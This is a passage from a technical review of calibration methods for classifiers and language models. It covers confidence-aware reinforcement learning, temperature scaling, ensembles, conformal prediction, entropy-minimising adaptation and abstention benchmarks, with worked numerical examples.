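For an overconfident model this is negative, which means the two directions conflict. Correct responses have higher confidence, so making them more common raises average confidence, while the calibration objective requires lowering it.

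However, the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target in the calibration loss. In training, accuracy rises too. Suppose a model is right half the time, with confidence 0.95 in its right responses and 0.85 in its wrong ones. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong to right responses raises accuracy by 0.01 but average confidence by only 0.001, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.391. If ℓ is the squared gap and accuracy can change, the inner product becomes

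2 × (confidence − accuracy) × [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

Because φ lies between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the variance, so calibration and accuracy don't conflict under this loss when the model is overconfident. This fits the earlier finding that ECE often falls as reinforcement learning raises accuracy. Ma and colleagues' result therefore applies to methods that push confidence towards the model's current accuracy, but it doesn't show that calibration and accuracy conflict in general.

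The two could also interfere through RLCR's reward. If the model states a confidence of q, a right answer gets 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one gets −q², a difference of 2q. On a hard problem where the model accurately states a confidence of 0.1, the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards restores the scale only if every response in the group states the same confidence. Neither paper tests this explanation.

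### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), a method from Ma and colleagues, splits each response into a block with the reasoning and answer and a block with a stated confidence. GRPO computes an advantage for each block from that block's reward and applies it only to that block's tokens. The penalty for stating too high a confidence therefore doesn't directly apply to the reasoning that led to a right answer.

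The reasoning block gets the usual reward for correctness. The confidence block gets

reward = −|stated confidence − target|

target = 0.5 × group's accuracy + 0.5 × this response's correctness

If six of eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group's accuracy makes the target less noisy, and the individual result encourages the model to distinguish its right responses from wrong ones.

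Absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule. If the model in the example can't tell which of its responses are right, its true chance of success is 0.75, but it does best by stating 0.875, the more common target. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training yields the right confidence under a strictly proper scoring rule, so their theorem doesn't cover the absolute-error reward they used.

The table gives average results for Qwen3-8B on five collections of mathematics problems.

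| Method | Kind of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Starting model | token probability | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| GRPO | stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO | token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| RLCR | stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched GRPO's accuracy. It improved on RLCR mostly in accuracy. Damani and colleagues had found that RLCR reduced accuracy very little, so how much a combined reward lowers accuracy seems to depend on the model and the problems.

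Removing the separation from DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled ECE to 0.258. RLCR also combines its rewards, but its ECE was much lower, so combining them can't alone explain this version's poor calibration. Using only the group's accuracy as the target raised ECE to 0.209, while using only individual correctness gave an ECE of 0.138 and lowered accuracy to 58.7%.

The method also helped weaker models, but it didn't make them well calibrated on hard problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 5% of AIME 2024 after DCPO and still had an ECE of 0.367. With the larger Qwen3-14B, DCPO and RLCR had similar ECEs on most of the five collections, and DCPO was more accurate on all of them.

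### Several answers with probabilities

A single answer with one number leaves out what the model considers the alternatives to be. In March 2026, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to lists of answers. The model reasons once, then gives K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences:

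reward = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

The same calculation shows that the model should list the K most probable answers and give each one a confidence equal to the probability that it is right. When only one answer can be right, another rule keeps the confidences from adding up to more than 1.

In one of the paper's examples, the model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. This stated distribution has an entropy of 1.09 nats. The model could produce the same text every time, with no token entropy, and still express that uncertainty.

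The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis, HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and short programming tasks. They compared the lists with sets of independent samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR.

| Task | Method | Right answers per set | Tokens per set | Accuracy of one chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | separate samples | 0.65 | 1,378 | 55% |
| Diagnosis | list | 0.77 | 510 | 43% |
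| HotpotQA | separate samples | 0.22 | 1,782 | 17% |
| HotpotQA | list | 0.27 | 622 | 19% |
| Programming | separate samples | 0.89 | 518 | 27% |
| Programming | list | 1.38 | 251 | 48% |

Lists contained more right answers and took fewer than half the tokens. On diagnosis, however, the first answer in the list was right less often than an answer from the single-answer model, so a list is worse there for a user who reads only one answer.

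Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for the set as a whole, meaning that its combined confidence more closely matches the chance that at least one answer is right. The individual confidences can still be wrong. If two answers have confidences of 0.6 and 0.3 but true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, the total is correct but each confidence is off by 0.3.

### What a model learns about its own accuracy

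These methods train a model to predict whether it will be right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer investigated what ten small open models use to make such predictions. They trained each model to estimate its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before it answered. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option.

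They compared the trained confidence with this accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's answers are:

consistency = 1 − H(p)/log M

Here H(p) is the entropy over the M options. A model that always gives the same answer has a consistency of 1, whether or not the answer is right.

Before training, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy on the test questions was only 0.04. After training, it was 0.73. Confidence was measured differently in the two cases, since the trained models produced it through an added output layer instead of in words. The test questions came from topics that the models hadn't trained on, but some of these topics were much closer to the training data than others.

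On arithmetic, where the test problems resembled the training problems, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On unfamiliar medical topics, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science and medicine, the models' confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The farther a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency.

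Outside the training data, then, the models' confidence mostly reflected how consistent their answers were. Consistency is still useful, because a competent model's consistent answers are usually right, but it fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. Its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88, so confidence based on consistency would be about as high as on a question it reliably answers correctly. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B was strongly overconfident on many such questions, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

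Calibration training may therefore correct a consistent error on a familiar topic, where the model has learned how often it fails, but we shouldn't expect it to reveal such errors on unfamiliar ones. Xie and colleagues' success with supervised fine-tuning might not carry over to other tasks either, since they tested calibration on the same seven tasks they trained on. Yax and colleagues studied only small models that answered without reasoning first, so a model that checks its answer step by step might do better.

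Asking a model the same question several times doesn't expose consistent errors either. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared each answer with three further samples on 100 trivia questions. All three samples matched the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 compared with 0.765 and 0.790, so it can contain information that agreement among a few samples doesn't. The test included only 17 errors, too few to estimate how often it does.

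An entropy floor could make a model vary its answers where it now repeats a mistake, but it would also make the model vary its answers about well-known facts. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a more selective approach, which rewards right responses for agreeing in meaning and wrong ones for differing. Agreement then becomes a better sign of correctness, at least on questions like those in training. However, the reward depends on a checker that has the right answers, and on a new topic the model may repeat a false answer as consistently as a true one. Catching such errors requires evidence from outside the model, such as a retrieved document or a set of checked answers on the same topic.

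## How can uncertainty be recovered in a finished model?

For a classifier, dividing the logits by one well-chosen number usually removes most of the overconfidence if new data resemble the data used to choose that number. Language models are harder to correct because there are several ways to measure their confidence, and repeated samples often give the same wrong answer. A correction can make confidence match accuracy on average, but it can't recover information about which answers are wrong if the model's outputs no longer contain it.

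### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With two classes, a margin of 4 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.98. Setting T to 2 halves the margin and lowers the confidence to 0.88. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model still gives the same answer.

Engineers choose T by freezing the network and finding the temperature that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples kept out of training. The earlier two-class network is right 90% of the time, with a margin of 4 on right answers and −4 on wrong ones. Its best temperature is 1.82, which lowers its confidence to 0.90.

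Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, derive a useful condition for the best temperature. With β = 1/T, the slope of the loss is

d(NLL)/dβ = (NLL − average entropy)/β

At the best temperature, the NLL on the held-out examples therefore equals the average entropy of the corrected predictions. In the example, both are 0.33 nats. Before the correction, the NLL was 0.42 nats and the average entropy was 0.09. If the NLL is above the average entropy, T should be greater than 1.

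Temperature scaling fails if the network classifies every held-out example correctly. The loss then keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, so minimizing it would make the network completely certain. This can easily happen when the held-out set is small. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

The statistician David Cox used the same kind of multiplier in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. Guo and colleagues popularized it for neural networks in 2017 by comparing it with more elaborate corrections. The table gives some of the ECEs they measured.

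| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.255 |
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| 152-layer ResNet, ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.044 | didn't converge |
| 3-layer network, newsgroup posts | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.091 |

Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. With 100 classes it has 10,100 adjustable numbers, which Guo and colleagues fitted to only 5,000 images, so it overfitted badly. They also tried giving each class its own multiplier, but the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so one number was evidently enough to describe most of the overconfidence in these networks.

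### What one temperature can and can't do

Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a single prediction. They also show that, of all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the original in KL divergence. For example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.36 nats. The closest distribution with 0.9 nats has probabilities of 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12, which a temperature of about 2.7 produces. Temperature scaling therefore brings a prediction up to an entropy floor with the least change, but on its own, like the floor, it doesn't take into account whether the answer is right. The match between confidence and accuracy comes from fitting the temperature to labelled examples.

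They also prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes an answer. This is why attempts to improve on the method become complicated. A more flexible correction has to either risk changing answers or be nonlinear, for instance by using a small network to choose a different temperature for each input.

A single temperature can't repair a poor ranking of confidences. In a yes-or-no task, it moves every confidence towards or away from 0.5 without changing their order, so AUROC stays the same. With more classes, the order can change, but only because the logits of the less likely classes differ between inputs.

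The guarantee that raising the temperature never lowers entropy doesn't extend to whole texts. Language models apply the temperature separately at each token, because scaling the distribution over complete responses would require a sum over every possible response. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, 100 continuations are equally likely, and after B there is only one. At T = 1, the entropy of the full response is 3.44 nats. At T = 0.5, the model chooses A 69% of the time, so it reaches the varied continuations more often and the entropy is 3.81 nats. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 therefore makes the responses less varied. Mattei and Loureiro give a similar two-token example, though they leave open how often this happens in real models.

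### When the data change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out examples and later data come from the same distribution. Suppose the two-class network receives blurred photographs, and its accuracy falls to 70% while its margins stay the same. With T = 1.82, its confidence is still 0.90, 20 percentage points above its accuracy. The right temperature would be 4.7, but finding it requires labelled blurred photographs.

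This fits Karandikar and colleagues' results on damaged CIFAR images, where several losses designed for calibration did better than cross-entropy with temperature scaling.

### Clipping large features

In *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration*, Tao, Dong and Xu (2024) clip the features, the numbers from which the last layer computes the logits, to the range from −c to c. As with a temperature, they choose the c that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data.

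They tried clipping because a ResNet's confident errors on CIFAR-10 had unusually large values in some features, so clipping should affect those errors more than confident right answers. Among predictions with confidence above 0.95, clipping raised average entropy from 0.08 to 0.57 nats for wrong answers, but only from 0.003 to 0.15 for right ones. Unlike a single temperature, clipping can treat two predictions with the same logits differently, because their features may differ.

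Clipping alone gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in nine of ten network-dataset combinations, and using both was better than temperature scaling alone in all ten. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, ECE was 0.175 without correction, 0.057 with temperature scaling and 0.040 with clipping. Clipping can change a network's answers, but in six tests it changed accuracy by no more than about 0.2 percentage points.

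The benefit almost disappeared on a large Vision Transformer, whose ECE fell only from 0.052 to 0.050. Tao and colleagues point out that the model made no predictions with confidence above 0.99, so there was little extreme overconfidence to remove. Their tests don't establish whether clipping works better than temperature scaling on shifted data, where a better correction is most needed.

### Ensembles

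An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. When the networks disagree, the average is less confident than they are. Their disagreement, calculated with the earlier entropy formula, is a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It is meant to help detect unfamiliar inputs, on which a single network may be confidently wrong.

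In theory, more training data should reduce disagreement among an ensemble's networks, because fewer functions fit the data. More parameters should increase it, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) tested both expectations by varying the network width and the number of training examples in ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs.

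On MNIST, more data reduced disagreement as expected, but so did larger networks. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for large networks trained on few examples, where it should have been highest. Accuracy didn't fall as the networks grew, so a developer tracking only accuracy wouldn't notice the problem. Fellaji and Pennerath found similar patterns with Monte Carlo dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it.

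CIFAR-10 ensembles of large networks trained on few examples disagreed less about unfamiliar pictures of house numbers than about ordinary test images. Using disagreement to detect the house numbers was therefore worse than guessing. The same happened with small networks trained on many examples, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Why larger networks may disagree less

Kirsch (2024) suggests in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble internally. Averaging networks within groups reduces disagreement between the groups, even when the individual networks vary as much as before. Suppose each network is equally likely to give "yes" a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. The disagreement is 0.37 nats between single networks, 0.09 between groups of four and 0.02 between groups of sixteen. Comparing the group averages can't detect the differences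 that remain within each group.

Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Dividing them into fewer, larger groups reduced the disagreement between groups, which slowly became less useful for detecting house numbers. The explanation is less certain for ordinary wide networks. In theory, infinitely wide networks learn the same function from any random start under certain conditions, which would also remove disagreement, but Kirsch calls the connection with internal averaging speculative.

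Kirsch looked for an ensemble hidden inside one wide MNIST network by selecting ten subsets of its weights. The selection favoured subsets that fitted the training data but differed from one another. Their predictions disagreed nearly as much as those of ten fully trained networks. However, searching for subsets that differ may create variety that the original network never used. The extracted ensemble's entropy was also worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's softmax entropy.

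Kirsch then extracted ensembles from large, already trained image classifiers by treating predictions from different parts of an image as separate members. With ResNets, disagreement among these members was generally better than the original model's entropy for deciding which predictions to reject, but calibration error was worse. Temperature scaling changed which method did best. Extraction is a promising way to get a second signal from a finished network, but it does not replace calibration.

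Low disagreement can still be informative. In Kirsch's MNIST ensembles, disagreement shrank as the networks grew wider, but its AUROC for separating digits from pictures of clothing improved slightly. A fixed threshold for flagging unfamiliar inputs, if chosen for a small model, would miss more of them on a larger one, even if disagreement ranked the inputs just as well.

### Training an ensemble to disagree

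If new training is possible, each member can have a slight preference for a different class. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, call this conflictual loss. For a member assigned to class c, the loss on an example with label y is

loss = −log p_y − 0.05 log p_c

This has the same effect as adding one false example of class c for every 20 real ones. Label smoothing instead moves all members towards the same uniform distribution, which makes them more alike.

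These results are averages over a wide range of network and dataset sizes. On CIFAR-10, disagreement rose from 0.10 for an ordinary ensemble to 0.51, and AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images rose from 0.69 to 0.74. The Brier score improved from 0.589 to 0.528, with almost the same accuracy. Larger networks now disagreed more, as theory predicts. But on MNIST, AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.86, and on house numbers, disagreement predicted errors less well.

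Some of this disagreement comes from the loss rather than from missing knowledge. If an input always has the same label, a member assigned to another class still minimizes its loss by giving that other class a probability of 0.05. In an ensemble of ten for ten classes, this leaves about 0.10 nats of disagreement however much data the members are trained on. The designer therefore sets part of the uncertainty by choosing a number, as with an entropy floor.

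### Reading uncertainty from a finished language model

Few users can afford to train several large language models, so most methods estimate uncertainty from the outputs of one. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that asking chat models trained with human feedback to state their confidence as a number often worked better than reading their token probabilities. On three sets of factual questions, stated confidence often cut ECE by about half.

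Later results don't support preferring stated confidence in general. It was the worst calibrated measure in Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, but it identified errors better than agreement did on Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compares several signals for detecting errors, mainly using the chat version of Qwen3-14B. The table gives each signal's AUROC on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

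| Signal | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy of one answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Similarity to five further samples | 0.59 | not tested |
| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 0.54–0.55 | not tested |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Length of the answer | near 0.5 | 0.85 |

On TruthfulQA, no signal was strong. Asking the model to judge its own answers was worse than chance, because it labeled about 90% of them true when only 42% were correct. Token entropy did slightly better than the sampling methods and required no additional text.

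On GSM8K, token entropy helped identify which answers to trust. Keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. But keeping the shortest half instead raised it to 96.0%, and combining entropy with length brought almost no further improvement. Long solutions are a sign of hard problems on this benchmark, which may not be true elsewhere.

A signal can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Liu converted token entropy into a confidence score, which had an ECE of 0.182 on TruthfulQA. Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and a constant to labelled examples, reduced this to 0.021. The kind of correction used for classifiers can therefore also fix a language model's average confidence, even when the AUROC stays near 0.6.

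### When all samples agree

Sampling methods cannot measure uncertainty when every sample has the same meaning. Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from Qwen3-14B. All ten fell into one group for 40% of questions when grouped by word overlap, and for 79% when grouped by embedding similarity. Semantic entropy is always zero on those questions, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Token entropy still had an AUROC of about 0.6 on them.

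The percentages depend heavily on the method used to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. On 200 of the questions, Liu also used the original method for semantic entropy, in which trained models judge whether each answer implies the other. All the answers then fell into a single group for only 6% to 9% of questions. Embeddings may merge answers that differ in an important detail, while the entailment models may separate paraphrases.

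Another problem is that Liu reports the share of questions with only one group of answers rising from 60% to 92% when the similarity threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90. A stricter threshold can't have this effect if answers are grouped when their similarity exceeds it. In the study's separate test of Mistral-7B, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 cut the share from 78% to 14%, which is the expected direction.

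Answer length also affects how varied the answers look. On 50 questions, the share whose answers all fell into one group by word overlap was 32% when answers stopped at 40 tokens, as in the main test, but 8% at 200 tokens. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 reduced the share only from 62% to 38%, so more random sampling didn't restore much variety.

Liu attributes the loss of variety to post-training. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave answers that all fell into one group on 1% of the same 200 questions, and the chat version did so on 28.5%. For other chat models, the share ranged from 0.5% to 5.5%. The evidence that DPO in particular is responsible is weak. In one family of models, the share rose from zero to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and then to 4% after DPO, but the second increase amounts to only five questions. In another family, the average number of groups rose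 slightly after DPO and RLVR.

Other work supports the general effect but not these percentages. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variety of a model's outputs compared with supervised fine-tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement among samples was less reliably calibrated after post-training, and Meyer and colleagues saw models repeat the same error in every sample. The 40–79% range from Liu's single-author study is best treated as one estimate for one model, short answers and two ways of grouping them.

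### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of correcting a probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to make such sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

For a classifier, a simple version starts with n labelled examples that played no part in training. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct class. For an error rate α, we sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

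⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new input's set contains every class whose score is no higher than this threshold.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, we take the 90th score. If it is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. If three classes have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee holds because, if the new example is drawn in the same way as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The model's accuracy affects only the size of the sets, so a poor model can meet the guarantee with sets too large to be useful.

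The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled examples and the new one is equally likely. A change in the data or the model breaks this condition. If a threshold was set using clear photographs, the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to blurred ones.

The guarantee is also an average over inputs and possible calibration sets. If easy and hard inputs are equally common, prediction sets that contain the right answer for 99% of easy inputs and 81% of hard ones reach 90% overall. A threshold calculated from 99 calibration examples typically has a success rate that differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

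For free text, the possible answers usually have to come from the model's own samples. If ten samples all give the same wrong answer, no threshold can add the right one to the prediction set. A conformal method can instead decide when to abstain, but Liu notes that it still needs a signal that identifies likely errors.

### How adaptation can bring the collapse back

Some systems keep adjusting a model after deployment, using new inputs without labels. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) adapted image classifiers by changing a few parameters in their normalisation layers to minimise the entropy of the predictions. This lowered error rates on damaged images because familiar classes became easier to separate.

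The objective has the same weakness as training on cross-entropy after every answer is right, but without even a label to oppose a wrong answer. With two classes, let p be the probability of class A and m its logit minus the other one. The slope of the entropy is

dH/dm = −m p (1 − p)

Minimising entropy therefore moves m further from zero. If the model gives the wrong class a slightly higher probability than the right one, the update widens that gap.

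Adaptation can therefore undo a correction. If it only increases the margins of the calibrated two-class network from 2.2 to 8, confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.9997 while accuracy stays at 90%. The adaptation objective still improves, because entropy falls almost to zero.

A model can reach zero entropy even more simply by assigning every input to the same class with complete certainty. The average prediction over many inputs can reveal this failure, since its entropy should be near 2.30 nats when ten classes are equally common. But a model can pass this check and still be overconfident if it spreads its predictions across the classes and is certain of each one. Detecting that requires some labelled examples from the new data, which can also show when to stop adapting the model or return to its original parameters.

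### How often current models abstain

Public tests of deployed language models more often measure whether the models decline to answer than whether their probabilities are calibrated. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its main score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and gives nothing for declining, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

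The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

In one version of Artificial Analysis's rankings, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a main score of 43. The score's range of −100 to 100 fits the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If it is calculated that way, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 73%, so it usually guessed when it couldn't give the right answer. In a version that listed older models, Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, because it mostly declined the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

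These rates measure how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, not how well calibrated it is. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 24 wrongly, and declines the other 16. Its hallucination rate is 60%, but if it gave each answer a confidence of 0.71, it would be calibrated, because 60 of its 84 answers were right. Another model might answer 50 correctly and 2 wrongly and decline the rest, for a rate of 4%. If it gave each answer a confidence of 0.70, it would be badly underconfident, because 96% of its answers were right.

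A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. In the rankings that Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate is informative only alongside accuracy and the number of questions the model attempted.

### What to check after a model update

An update can change a model's logits, its wording and how often it guesses. Temperatures, conformal thresholds and abstention rules fitted to the old version may therefore fail on the new one, even if accuracy has improved. Engineers should refit them on recent labelled examples, then test them on held-out examples.

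Comparing NLL with average entropy on a classification or multiple-choice task quickly indicates whether the new probabilities are too concentrated. ECE and AUROC help show what kind of repair the system needs. If only ECE has worsened, a new temperature may be enough. If AUROC has fallen, the system needs a better signal, such as an ensemble or evidence from retrieved documents.

For a language model, it also helps to draw about ten answers per question and count the different meanings among them. The count depends on how the answers are grouped, so someone should read a sample of the groups, especially those in which every answer is wrong. The prompt, sampling temperature and length limit should match those in actual use. Results on rare topics and unusual inputs should be reported separately, because an overall average can hide a failure there.

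The old and new versions of a model should be tested on the same questions. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience in October 2026, most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. The number of questions also matters, because at 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point difference between versions may be chance. For abstention, the counts of right, wrong and declined answers are more informative than a single rate, since they show whether an update reduced errors or only made the model decline questions it used to answer correctly.
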